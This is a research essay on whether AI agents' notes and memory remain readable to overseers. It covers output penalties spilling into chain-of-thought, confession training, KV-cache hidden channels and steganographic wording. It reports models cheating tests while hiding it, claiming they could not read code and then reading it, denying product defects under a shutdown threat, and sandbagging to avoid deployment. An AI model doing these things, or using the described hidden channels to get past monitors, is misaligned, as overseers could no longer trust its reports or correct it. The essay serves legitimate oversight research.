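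It is much less clear how often a model would disguise penalised content instead of dropping it. The researchers had discouraged dropping the reasoning. In the coin task, a response of 30 tokens or fewer lost 2 points, twice what a correct answer earned. In the story task, they adjusted the reward because the model's reasoning otherwise tended to collapse and its answers got worse. An early version of that reward led the model to write random words that weren't names and stop trying to solve the problem. Without such safeguards, a model seems more likely to drop penalised content than to put it into code.

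Notes may be a harder case than reasoning, because an agent loses more by leaving something out of them. Suppose an agent fakes the result of a refund test on Monday by writing the expected amount straight into the program. During that session, it doesn't need to mention the fake in its chain of thought, because the code is still in its context window. On Tuesday the context is empty, and if the agent changes the refund rules without knowing about the fake, the test may fail and reveal it. A note saying "refund test is faked, don't touch the amount" would prevent that, but a grader that reads the notes would penalise the note.

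The note "Keep Monday's refund amount" would serve the agent nearly as well, and the grader might accept it. This wording is a euphemism, much closer to writing "times" for an asterisk than to writing R for heads. The small models repeatedly found substitutes like "times", but only occasionally found arbitrary codes like R. A monitor that searches notes for strange symbols would therefore miss the more likely kind of disguise. To catch it, the monitor would have to compare the note with what the agent did on Monday.

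## Is it enough to leave the notes ungraded?

A developer could avoid this trade-off by giving the model a place to write and never letting what it writes there affect the reward. In the cost model, this sets the content penalty g to zero, so plain notes are the better option whenever they take little enough effort to use. Some companies already try to treat the chain of thought this way. After its grading accidents, OpenAI said it still aims to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning.

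The developer still has to grade something, though, usually the model's answers and actions. Grading those can change what the model writes everywhere else.

### Grading answers changes the reasoning

Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) found that penalizing what small Qwen models write in their output can also change their ungraded reasoning. In one puzzle, the model read which objects set off a detector and had to work out whether a new object would. It reasoned first, then gave its answer with a short explanation. The researchers took away reward when the explanation contained the word "detector", but they never graded the reasoning. The word became rarer in the reasoning too, and in some runs it disappeared.

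That might be only a change of vocabulary, but another task involved real cheating. The model worked at a command line, in a folder containing a program that checked its answer. The researchers had added a random number to the correct answer, so the model could pass only by tampering with the program or reading the answer out of its code. They penalised explanations that mentioned reading the code. The grader, GPT-4.1-mini, saw neither the model's commands nor its reasoning. The model kept cheating but mentioned it less in both its explanations and its reasoning. In most attempts, it claimed that it couldn't read the code and then read it in the same turn.

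A commenter asked the researchers how hard they had needed to try. They replied that it had not been very hard, since the banned words were the first ones they tested. But Skaf and colleagues needed carefully chosen settings to get a code in one run out of three. Training a model to leave something out is evidently much easier than training it to write in code.

### How the penalty reaches the reasoning

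Suppose a model writes reasoning z and then an output o, and earns T − P, where T rewards solving the task and P is a penalty on the output. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights in the average direction of

(T − P)·∇log p(z) + (T − P)·∇log p(o | z).

Here ∇log p(z) is the change to the weights that would make this reasoning more likely, and ∇log p(o | z) is the change that would make this output more likely after that reasoning. Drori and colleagues found a way the penalty can leak through each half of the formula.

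In the left half, P multiplies the reasoning term even though P depends only on the output. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model always solves the task, which earns 1, and loses 1 if its explanation mentions the cheat. It mentions the cheat 60% of the time after candid reasoning and 10% of the time after bland reasoning. The model therefore earns 0.4 on average after candid reasoning and 0.9 after bland reasoning, so training makes bland reasoning more likely. This has the same effect as a penalty of 0.5 on the content of candid reasoning, though the developer never set one. The researchers call this conditional feedback spillover.

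Training that targets only the output can still change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. A change that makes the model less likely to mention cheating in its explanation may make it less likely to mention cheating anywhere. This is called parametric feedback spillover, and it could happen even if the reasoning had no influence on the output.

### Separate weights and separate rewards

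Using two models blocks the parametric route. In "Mind & Face", which grew out of a proposal by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, one model (the mind) writes the reasoning and another (the face) reads it and writes the output. Training the face to produce clean output doesn't change the mind's weights. But if the mind's reward is still T − P, it earns more for reasoning that leads the face to say nothing incriminating.

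To block that conditional route, Drori and colleagues removed P from the left half of the formula, a change they call reward targeting. The reasoning is still rewarded for solving the task, but the penalty applies only to the output. In the invented example, candid and bland reasoning would then both earn a reward of 1.

They tried the two remedies together in three settings, averaging over ten runs of each.

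| Setting | What the output penalty covered | Result with both remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an answer in a checking program | Mentioning the program | No spillover, and reward stayed high |
| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial | Writing out the expanded derivative | Most of the expanded derivatives returned to the reasoning, with the same reward |
| Answering questions with a planted hint | Mentioning the hint | The monitor detected hints about as well as with no penalty, but reward fell almost to zero |

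The researchers count gains in two of the three settings, but one of those gains provides little evidence about concealment. As a commenter pointed out, a model can factor the derivative without expanding it, so if the expanded form is missing from the reasoning, the model may really have switched methods. The researchers agreed that this setting shows a change in reasoning rather than obfuscation. That leaves one clear success against concealment and one case where the combined remedy ruined the training. In the hint task, each remedy also worked by itself, with a smaller loss of reward.

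Mind & Face also takes more computing. Both sets of weights have to stay in memory, and the face has to build its own KV cache from the mind's text. The researchers put the upper limit at twice the usual computation, and their unoptimised runs took 30% longer. A side benefit of the separate cache is that the mind can pass information to the face only through text.

These models left out reasoning that they didn't need to write, or wrote things that contradicted their actions, but none of them invented a code. The results are therefore compatible with the necessity argument. They concern the kind of short, optional admission that a model can leave out even when it has a scratchpad.

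### Concealment learned elsewhere

Anwar and colleagues report that Hadida and colleagues found in 2026 that obfuscation learned from output supervision can generalise to unseen tasks. Penalising outputs in only a few training tasks may therefore not contain the problem. If obfuscation also carries over from reasoning to notes, a model could write evasive notes in a file that nobody has graded.

A model may even learn to conceal things without any reward. Anwar and colleagues repeated an experiment in which Haskins and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on invented documents. Some documents taught the model to conceal product defects from customers. Others described a monitor that read the model's reasoning, and a threat of shutdown if the monitor found it planning to conceal something. None contained examples of disguised reasoning.

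In conversations where there was a defect, the model denied it 0.7% of the time before this training and 55.6% of the time afterwards. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught only 39.5% of the later denials. Leaving a notes file ungraded wouldn't remove this kind of pressure, because it comes from what the model has learned about its readers. The setting was extreme, though, because the model learned the deception as well as the threat from the documents.

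### When the reward contradicts the prompt

Tianyi Lorena Yan and John Hewitt found that reasoning can become uninformative even when nobody penalises candour in any text. For *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, they trained three open models with rewards that depended only on the output and contradicted the instructions:

- The prompt set a word limit, and the model earned reward only for exceeding it.
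- The prompt asked the model to judge two answers fairly, and the reward favoured the one labelled as coming from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude. People had rated the two answers equally.
- The prompt asked for code that passed every test, and the reward went only to code that passed some tests and failed others.

The control models received rewards that matched the prompt. By the end of training, the models with faulty rewards "hacked" in 87% of their answers, meaning they did what the reward favoured instead of following the prompt. The controls did so in 5% of theirs. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks.

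In the word-limit task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times the permitted length. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Training had taught these models to give the rewarded answers but never required their reasoning to match. They had no reason to fear being caught. Their knowledge of which answers were rewarded was in the weights, so more space for notes would have given them no extra reason to write it down.

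The reasoning still carried information, however. Yan and Hewitt had the original models, which hadn't received the faulty training, write answers from the reasoning in the word-limit task. Between 85% and 93% of those answers broke the limit. The reasoning often contained a long list of topics to cover, and a model that covers them all will write too much. Such a list is readable and contains no code, but it doesn't state a decision to break the rule. It is therefore a hidden state channel for any reader who doesn't realize that covering the list makes the answer too long.

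Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They gave Qwen models hard mathematics problems and used a faulty grader that accepted any negative number. A model rewarded only for its answer wrote reasoning that looked genuine, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave a negative number. Reasoning also became misleading when models translated mathematical statements into the proof language Lean and were rewarded for any translation that compiled.

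Another model scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility (how easily a person could follow it) and coverage (how completely it explained the answer). Legibility was nearly perfect in both tasks, but coverage was 2.1 in mathematics and only 1.0 in Lean. Coverage isn't a reliable test of honesty. When the researchers also rewarded the mathematics model for getting past a monitor, its coverage rose to 3.3, but it fooled the monitor more often.

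Ordinary training may do less damage, because its rewards usually agree with the prompt. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time had not meaningfully reduced monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that training with rewards a program could verify improved monitorability, although the gains were negligible when the tasks were too hard. But OpenAI's policy of not grading the reasoning didn't prevent the later decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability. One possible cause is Astra's greater ability to work without writing out its reasoning, which would need a different remedy.

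### Telling the model what the reward favours

The models in Yan and Hewitt's experiments mostly reasoned about whatever the prompt mentioned. That suggested putting the true aim of the reward into the prompt. But a developer who knew a reward was faulty would fix it, so the method has to infer the aim from the training itself.

Yan and Hewitt trained each model once and saved samples of its answers and their rewards during training. They showed another model the five questions on which the rewards varied most, and it proposed eight descriptions of what the reward favoured. They kept the description that most increased an untrained model's reward when they added it to the prompt. One description read: "The reward function favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality."

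They then restarted training from the original model and included the description in the prompt for half of the attempts. They left the description out when updating the weights, so the model learned to state the aim without seeing it. A typical line of reasoning in the coding task became "We need to produce buggy solution".

The monitor now caught 85% of the hacks instead of 18%. Yan and Hewitt also used two scores that reward a monitor for catching problems and for leaving innocent answers alone:

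| What the monitor had to tell from the reasoning | Ordinary training | With the description | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether this answer was a hack | 0.13 | 0.37 | 24 points |
| Whether the model had trained on the faulty reward | 0.17 | 0.59 | 42 points |

Part of the difference comes from coding answers that failed every test. The researchers didn't count these as hacks because the faulty reward required passing at least one test. Flagging them therefore lowered a monitor's score, even when the reasoning included an explicit plan to write bad code.

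The models still hacked in 79% of answers, so the description mostly made the behaviour visible and did little to stop it. It also caused false alarms. In the judging task, the correct reward favoured equal scores because people had rated the answers equally. The description instructed the control model to aim for a tie regardless of quality, and the monitor then flagged the control model's reasoning as suspicious.

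Telling a model what is rewarded can backfire if the reward applies to its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested this with their reward for reasoning that makes the answer easy to predict. When the prompt told GPT-OSS-120B about the reward, the share of its chains of thought that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. A judge labelled only about 1% of the attempts as deliberate gaming, and the measured reward rose slightly. Still, a developer who tells a model how its notes are scored should expect it to write some of them to raise the score.

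### Paying for an honest report

None of these experiments rewarded the model for an admission itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to do so. After the model answers, it receives a new instruction to write a report. In the report, it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and describes anything it was unsure about.

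A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and that score affects only the confession. If the model cheats and admits it, it keeps its reward for the cheating and earns another for the admission. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an "anonymous tip line" where the informer also keeps the proceeds. Confessions are therefore graded, but the grading favours disclosure.

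OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those with no violation. If the model had broken instructions in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is more likely to be rewarded in a confession than in an answer, so a model that fools the grader of its answers won't necessarily learn to fool the grader of its confessions. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt passes 10% of the time, while a trick passes 50% of the time. Training on the answers then favors the trick. A lie in the confession might also succeed 50% of the time, but the model can easily show how the trick worked, and the grader can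 easily check. If the grader accepts such an admission more than half the time, admitting the trick gets a higher average reward than lying about it.

OpenAI tested this with a weak grader that was bad at counting words. The model was asked to write sentences of set lengths and learned to put "(12)" after a sentence whether or not it had twelve words. As training went on, the grader got worse at spotting failures in the answers. The same weak model graded the confessions, yet these became more accurate, and they eventually disclosed nearly all of the model's failures.

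Most of the remaining omissions occurred because the model didn't realise it had failed. A more troubling exception appeared in a test for sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. The prompt said that a score above 50% would prevent the model's deployment. After confession training, the model did worse on this test. Barak and colleagues found that in most of the failures it admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it was trying to stay under the threshold. They call these cases borderline, but a safety team would most want to know the motive.

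A confession also covers only the questions the model is asked. Barak and colleagues tested whether monitors could tell when a hint or bias had influenced an answer. In many cases, the monitors did worse with confessions than with chains of thought.

Confessions work with a single set of weights. Barak and colleagues think this may help, because the model can consult its own activations from the answer while writing the confession. The order also matters here, because a confession comes after the answer and so can't make the answer more incriminating. Training therefore gives the model no incentive to clean up the confession for the answer's sake. OpenAI found that confessions worked even when the model had answered without any chain of thought, so they might still work in models that reason mostly in their layers.

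### What this means for a notes file

Notes differ from confessions because the agent will use them later. Suppose the agent that faked a refund test on Monday left itself a candid note about it. After reading the note on Tuesday, the agent is more likely to mention the fake in its report to the developer. If a grader penalises that report, and training credits Tuesday's reward to Monday's writing, the note loses reward even though nobody graded it.

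The most direct remedy is to separate the rewards. The developer could let Tuesday's reward for working code affect how the agent learns to write notes, but not the penalty for the report. If the developer blocked all reward, training would never teach the agent to write useful notes. The developer also has to avoid penalising honest reports about the fake, or the agent may learn to write a candid note and a dishonest report.

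In a different failure, the agent learns to do something its notes never mention. Describing the reward in the prompt would help with this, but the description has to be accurate, and Yan and Hewitt's method for finding an accurate one requires training the model twice.

The case for separate weights is weaker. They block one known route, and Drori and colleagues' combined remedy did well in the terminal task, but an early version of Mind & Face on its own gave very uneven results in the detector puzzle. Separate weights can also make the notes incomplete without any deliberate concealment. If a separate model did the work, it could learn a shortcut that the model writing the notes had no information about.

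A developer could also have the agent add a confession to each day's notes and reward it for being honest. If the agent reads the confession the next morning, it influences graded work, and the pressure to hide information returns unless the rewards are separate. That pressure is gone if the agent never rereads the confession, but then it has to keep the fact about the refund test somewhere else.

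## Does a readable memory contain everything the model carries forward?

An agent could write plain, honest notes and still remember things that aren't in them. Whether it can depends on what the software keeps besides the notes when it clears the agent's context.

### What survives besides the notes

Several designs carry forward only text, and *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main ones. MemAgent reads a long document in chunks and overwrites a text memory of limited size after each chunk. MEM1 does much the same for an agent between its calls to tools. In InftyThink+, the model works on a mathematics problem, summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The software discards the earlier reasoning along with its keys and values, so anyone who reads the task and the summary has seen everything the model can use, unless the wording conceals something.

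Kontonis and colleagues at Microsoft Research built a system also called MEMENTO. Their models write summaries too, but when the software deletes the earlier reasoning, it keeps the summary's entries in the KV cache. The model computed those entries while it could still see the reasoning, so they may hold more information than the summary's text.

Other designs have no readable notes. A gist token stands in for a passage, and its cache entries hold a compressed version that the model has learned to use. *AbridgeKV* (2026) applies a similar idea to finished blocks of reasoning, shrinking their cache to a quarter or an eighth of its size. MemoryLLM, which Zhoubian and colleagues list in their survey, keeps a lasting pool of vectors (lists of numbers) and updates it while the model is in use. Another survey, *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), calls shortened text "lossy" and vectors of this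 kind "opaque". A vector may keep details that a written summary leaves out, but in a form that nobody can read.

How much a vector holds depends partly on how the model was trained. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained a second network to reconstruct a 512-token passage from the last vector that a small transformer had computed for it. The second network recovered about 5% of the tokens when the transformer had learned only to predict the next token, hardly more than from an untrained transformer. It recovered 43% when the transformer had learned to reproduce its input, and 95% for passages half as long. An ordinary KV cache may still hold a lot in total, because it has entries for every token in every layer.

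A memory can store a model's internal numbers and still be readable. *KV-LTM* (2026) proposes that a personal assistant save the whole KV cache of each past session along with the text. If the cache grows too big or the developer changes the model, the software uses the text instead.

| Design | Examples | What the model keeps | What a reader of the text could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from text | MemAgent, MEM1, InftyThink+ | Written notes | Anything the wording conceals |
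| Notes with their old cache entries | MEMENTO | Written notes, and numbers computed before the deletion | Anything the numbers add to the notes |
| Learned vectors | Gist tokens, AbridgeKV, MemoryLLM | Numbers | Nearly everything, since the numbers have no readable version |
| Full transcript with its cache | KV-LTM | All the text, and numbers computed from it | Conclusions the model reached without writing them |

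### What commercial agents keep

Anthropic's compaction produces readable notes. *Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025) gives an example in which Claude handles five customer service tickets and the software compacts the conversation after two of them. A summary replaces the earlier conversation and lists what Claude did with each ticket, which teams exist, what the help articles contained and what to do next.

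The example also shows how text-only memory loses details. The first summary includes one customer's full tracking number. The second, written two tickets later, includes only the customer's report that a tracking number was invalid. Claude then can't quote the number without looking it up again, and a person who reads the summary can tell that Claude no longer has it.

OpenAI's encrypted compaction item is harder to classify because the company doesn't specify whether it contains text or internal numbers. According to documentation quoted on OpenAI's developer forum in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the user's messages stay as they are, while the item replaces the assistant's messages, its tool calls and their results, and its encrypted reasoning, and "preserves the model's latent understanding". The word "latent" suggests internal numbers. But OpenAI's current guide also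 refers to the model producing "the summary", so the item may well contain ordinary text that OpenAI could read and its customers can't.

OpenAI's Codex, one of the most widely used programming agents, calls this form of compaction automatically, according to Vercel, a hosting company that passes requests on to OpenAI. A Codex user can still save the visible conversation, including every command and its result, but can't find out which parts of it remain in the agent's memory.

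### How MEMENTO writes its summaries

Kontonis and colleagues started from 228,000 long chains of thought written by an existing model. A GPT-5 model scored each gap between sentences as a place to cut, and an algorithm then chose cuts that fell at natural breaks and gave blocks of similar length. The GPT-5 model compressed each block into a summary, and another call to it graded the summary out of 10 and listed what was missing. One first draft recorded only a plan to use dynamic programming, a standard technique, and the grader flagged the missing formula and probabilities. Revision raised the share of summaries scoring 8 or more from 28% to 92%.

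On average, a block of about 1,150 tokens became a summary of about 194 tokens. The summaries are terse but readable. For a problem about number sequences that start at 4 and contain both 24 and 34, one summary recorded that the step between terms must divide both 20 and 30, so it is 1, 2, 5 or 10.

The researchers then trained several open models on these examples in two stages. In the first, the models could attend to all earlier tokens and learned to alternate between blocks and summaries. In the second, the software masked each block once its summary was complete, so later tokens could attend to the summary but not to the block. In ordinary use, the software deletes the block's cache entries. For most of the models, this cut the cache's peak size by a factor of two to three.

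### The same words with a different cache

A token's cache entries, its keys and values, depend on everything the model could attend to when it computed them. Suppose a model works through an equation in one block of text, rejects x = 12 because of a sign error, and settles on x = 7. The summary contains only "x = 7", but the entries for "7" may also reflect the rejected attempt. If the software deletes the block and has the model read "x = 7" afresh, the same token gets different entries. The model can rebuild the original entries only if it rereads the deleted block too. *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* (2026) cites earlier work in which models stored conclusions in the cache while reading, without writing them down.

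Kontonis and colleagues tested whether these richer entries matter by running their trained version of Qwen3-8B on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians. In the normal condition, the model kept the summary entries it had computed while each block was still in context. In the restart condition, it wrote each summary in the same way, but the software then discarded the cache and had the model reprocess the problem and all the summaries so far. This changed only the summaries' cache entries, not their words.

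Accuracy fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. The researchers ran each problem 64 times in the normal condition but only 8 times in the restart condition. Those 240 restart attempts still give a standard error of at most about three points, so chance can't explain a 15-point fall. The damage probably built up over a solution, because the rebuilt entries affected how the model wrote the next block, and that block's summary affected the one after. The researchers conclude that information reaches later reasoning through both the text and the cache.

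### Looking for a passcode in the cache

To find out what a summary's cache entries could contain, Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of existing solutions, whose summaries had nothing to do with the passcode. They ran the model over this text and trained a small network, called a probe, to guess each digit from those entries. They tested the probe on passcodes it hadn't seen in training.

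| Summary | Could the model see the passcode while processing it? | Digits recovered, Qwen3-8B | Digits recovered, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No, the passcode came later | About 10% | About 10% |
| Second | Yes | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Third | No, the software had removed the block | 26.7% | 23.0% |

Guessing would score 10%, so the second summary's entries held a lot of information that its words did not. Some of that information also reached the third summary, which could only have got it through the second summary's entries.

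The trace in the third summary is faint. If the probe's errors on the five digits were independent, it would get a whole passcode right about once in 700 attempts. The trace also isn't evidence that the model was trying to remember the passcode, which was useless for the mathematics. The researchers also trained a tiny transformer on a simpler task and found that a similar leak stayed at 17–19% while accuracy on the task rose from 77% to 95%. They conclude that the leak comes from how transformers work, not from training.

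This supports the added-capacity view for storage, since the cache still held extra information when the model wrote a summary. But a probe can find information that the model never uses. The evidence that the model used the extra information comes from the restart test, which also has a weakness.

### Was the model just unprepared for the restart?

In the second stage of training, the model always used entries computed while the block was visible. In the restart condition, it had to use rebuilt entries, which it had never learned to do. Some of the 15 points may therefore come from lost information, and some from the mismatch between training and testing. Separating these effects would require training a second model with restarts from the beginning and comparing it with the first, each under the conditions it was trained on, which Kontonis and colleagues didn't do.

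The closest comparison comes from Penaloza, Malenfant and colleagues (2026), in *KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen models as agents in text adventures, simulated households and software repair. In some runs, the software kept the old cache entries after each compaction, and in others it rebuilt them from the remaining text. They tested each model with the same cache method it had trained with.

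The two approaches scored about equally. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in Python programs, an agent with rebuilt entries fixed 53.4% and an agent with kept entries fixed 52.7%, compared with 51.5% for one that never had to compact its context. In the two game settings, models with kept entries also did about as well as those with rebuilt ones, for most ways of choosing what to keep. If keeping entries raised scores by 15 points in general, these comparisons should have shown a similar gain.

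A mismatch is therefore a plausible explanation for much of the fall in MEMENTO, but the evidence isn't conclusive. An agent in a text adventure can look around the room again, whereas a model in the middle of a proof can't look up a step it has lost. The two software agents also differed in how much text they kept, and Penaloza and colleagues trained each only once.

There is better evidence that the entries kept in a model's cache carry information about text whose own entries are gone. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested five open models without extra training. Each model read a secret code followed by filler text, while the software kept only the latest 512 positions in the cache. After the software had dropped the code's own entry, the model had to pick the code from four candidates. Accuracy ranged from 32% for the smallest model to 100% for Meta's Muse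 Glimmer. When the models reread the last 512 tokens from scratch, they did no better than the 25% expected from guessing.

A mismatch can't explain this result, because these models normally reread text, and if anything was unfamiliar to them, it was the shortened cache. However, the information lasted better in some models than in others. With a slightly longer prompt, and the code ten positions outside the cache, Muse Glimmer still got 96% right and Mistral 7B 89%, while two Qwen models were back near chance. Both successful models have layers designed to attend to only a limited stretch of text, and DeLise and Cromelin suggest that training with such layers may teach a model to pass information along.

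Kept cache entries can also preserve information the developer wanted to remove. In an experiment in *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), models read an old delivery zone, a note about the route that followed from it, and then a new zone. Masking the old zone didn't help a Llama model give the current answer. Also recomputing everything after the old zone made its accuracy 18 points higher than masking alone, though with only 50 cases the true gain could be anywhere from 6 to 32 points. Two Qwen models were right every time in every condition. At least for some models, then, deleting a line from an agent's memory doesn't remove the line's influence unless the software also rebuilds the cache.

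The cache therefore carries information that the notes lack. It is less certain how much a model needs that information, and Penaloza and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn to work without it. If so, a developer who wants complete notes could close this hidden channel by restarting the model from text, with little loss of accuracy.

The cost would mostly be computing time. If a run has N tokens, the context holds at most B, and r tokens survive each compaction, then restarting makes the model reprocess an extra

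N·r / (B − r)

tokens. A summary that fills a quarter of the context adds N/3, but keeping nine tenths of the context adds 9N. Penaloza and colleagues found that keeping the entries made training between 1.2 and 11.3 times faster. Developers thus have a financial reason to choose the less readable design even if it makes their models no more accurate.

A monitor can learn more from the full transcript than from the notes alone. MEMENTO's software hides finished blocks from the model, but the developer can still save them for a monitor. The saved text would then contain most of what the cache carried forward. However, the monitor would have to read about six times as much, and it still couldn't tell which details the model had retained.

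### Reward can teach a model to use the cache

Penaloza and colleagues also tested whether training would lead a model to use the cache as a memory. They told a small Qwen model its assigned fruit, such as a mango, and had it count upwards from 1. They then deleted the assignment and asked the model which of five fruits it had been assigned. They rewarded the model only if it named the right fruit and had not mentioned any of the five while counting.

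After 100 training updates, the model recalled the fruit every time if it had counted for long enough, but it was unreliable after only 16 or 32 tokens of counting. The skill largely carried over to actors' names, which the researchers hadn't used in training. In a harder version, the assigned object was sometimes a television even though the question listed only fruits, and the model learned to answer "television".

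A reader of this text would see only "1 2 3 4 5". The counting therefore served as a hidden state channel, and rewarding the right answer was enough to create it. This was much easier than getting a model to invent a code in words, as in the coin experiment.

The difference probably comes from how training adjusts the model. When the software keeps the cache, the trainer can process the whole run in a single pass. The training algorithm can then calculate how small changes to the cache entries for "1 2 3" would affect the final answer, as it could with CycleGAN's pixels but can't with written words. In the cost model, c_H for the cache may therefore be low during training as well as in use.

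The model lost the reward if it wrote "mango", so it had no readable alternative to the cache, and the experiment doesn't show what it would do if it could also keep a note. With a notes file, the model might write "mango" there and never learn to use the cache. Or it might learn to do both, because using the cache takes no extra words.

### What reward does to the notes

Kontonis and colleagues then trained MEMENTO by reinforcement learning on mathematics, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model began to write fewer and longer blocks. This makes sense, because a model can consult every detail of a block until the block ends, so longer blocks let it put off relying on a summary.

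The researchers responded by capping blocks at 7,000 tokens, about six times the average length in the original data. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose from 57.3% to 64.9%, about the same as a comparable model that never deleted anything. But even with the cap, the cache's peak size grew by more than a third on competition mathematics and more than doubled on science questions.

The longer blocks are ordinary written reasoning, so the model wasn't hiding anything from a monitor that reads all of it, but someone who reads only the summaries would see less of the work. Kontonis and colleagues also kept the old cache entries during reinforcement learning. The fruit experiment suggests that reward could have made the model more dependent on those entries, but the researchers report the restart test only for the model before this training.

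Rewarding a model for its final answer gives it no direct reason to keep its notes complete. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) studied eleven ways of compressing the KV cache. It found that models could still answer correctly when the reasoning meant to support the answer had become invalid or incomplete, so a developer who checked only the answers wouldn't notice the problem.

How readable the notes are to outsiders may also depend on which parts of the system are trained. According to *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026), MemAgent's training applies the reward for the final answer to every earlier conversation, so a good answer reinforces all the notes that led to it. Memory-R1 trains one model to manage the notes and another to answer from them. If the writer and reader learn together, they can develop conventions that outsiders don't know. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* trains only the writer and rewards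 it when the facts in each chunk can be recalled from its notes. A reader that isn't learning can use only notes it already understands, which should keep the writing closer to ordinary language. But the training also penalises memory growth, which brings back some of the pressure to abbreviate.

### Do trained notes stay readable?

No published study appears to have directly tested whether people can still understand an agent's notes after reinforcement learning, and the closest studies measured something else. A direct test would show people notes from before and after training and check whether they can correctly say what each one means.

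*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) measured how far reinforcement learning moved an agent's behaviour from that of the original model. The agent saved and read its notes through ordinary file commands. The average divergence was 0.216 nats per token when the agent stored something, 0.075 when it retrieved something and 0.029 when it revised a note. At 0.216 nats, the tokens the agent chose were, on geometric average, about 24% more likely under the trained model than under the original. That change is small enough to make a wholesale switch to a private language unlikely. But training changed how the agent wrote notes more than how it used its memory in other ways, and a few familiar words could still have taken on new meanings despite the low divergence.

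*ViStep-RL* (2026) tested an agent that works with images and keeps up to eight short records. Three annotators rated 200 of its runs without knowing which model had produced them. They judged the sources of the records valid in 68.0% of cases after the paper's own form of reinforcement learning, 62.5% after a standard form, and 63.5% after training only on worked examples. They judged that the records supported what the agent did later in 55.0%, 51.0% and 45.0% of cases respectively. The annotators must have understood the runs well enough to rate them, which is mildly encouraging, but even with the best method, the records didn't support the agent's later actions in nearly half of the cases.

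## Can readable memory itself carry hidden content?

Even if an agent's notes are plain, complete and honest, and the software clears everything else when a session ends, the notes may still contain hidden information, because the agent chose how to word them. "The tests pass on the server" and "On the server, the tests pass" mean the same thing, so the agent could use the choice between them to encode something else. The best argument for the added-capacity view is that any memory that lets a model choose its words has room for a second message.

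### Letters that the warden can read

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, posed the problem in 1983 as a story about two prisoners in separate cells who want to plan an escape. They can communicate only through letters that the warden's agents carry, and the warden allows the letters on condition that he can read everything in them. The prisoners accept, and look for a way to pass secret messages in letters he can read in full.

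The story had a serious purpose. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998, *On The Limits of Steganography*). The sensors would report the number of missiles, for example, but not their location. Each side needed to know how the other's equipment might secretly transmit forbidden data.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives a simple version of the trick. The sender encrypts each message, and the warden has a key that decrypts it, so he can check that it contains only what he expected. But the sender secretly has two encryption keys, and a message encrypted with either one decrypts to the same text. One key stands for 0 and the other for 1, so the receiver gains one bit by working out which key the sender used. The warden finds nothing hidden because the bit is not in the text.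 Simmons also showed that some digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message, could carry as many hidden bits as the message had open ones.

An agent's notes can have parts like this too. A reader might understand every sentence in a file and still not know whether the agent picked a random-looking file name at random.

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) examined the related problem of how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without letting the program leak that data to its owner. Lampson listed memory first among the possible leaks, because a program that stores the data can pass it to its owner the next time the owner runs it. Lampson concluded that a confined program "must be memoryless".

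Even without memory, a program can leak data. Its owner has to receive a bill, and the program could encode data in the amount. A program that can only read certain files could also send a signal by holding them open, if the computer stops anyone else from writing to a file while it is in use. Cutting the program off from all other software would close these routes, but Lampson thought this impractical. One alternative was to have the customer calculate the bill from published prices. Another was to accept a small leak and limit its size. Lampson estimated that a bill with a restricted form can leak only "a few bits or tens of bits".

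A notes file resembles the bill. The developer permits it and the agent needs it, but a program the developer doesn't fully trust decides some of its contents.

### How much room is there?

A choice between two equally good phrasings carries one bit, so a file with 100 such choices can carry at most 100 bits. That is enough for a 30-digit number or about 21 random letters.

The true figure will usually be lower. Suppose the model normally uses one of two phrasings nine times out of ten. A monitor that counts phrases could notice if the model started using both equally. If the model keeps to its usual ratio, each choice carries only about 0.47 bits, and the file holds about 47 bits.

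Anderson and Petitcolas describe a more general limit. If a notes file can be compressed to 1,000 bits while preserving every word, and to 900 bits while preserving only the meaning, the 100-bit difference comes from free choices of wording. Those choices can hide at most 100 bits, but the writer can't tell from this limit how many of those bits are safe to use.

### Rewording as a defence

A warden who can change the letters as well as read them can destroy much of this hidden content. Anderson and Petitcolas recount how a censor once changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram. The recipient replied "is father dead or deceased?", which suggests that the exact wording had carried a hidden message.

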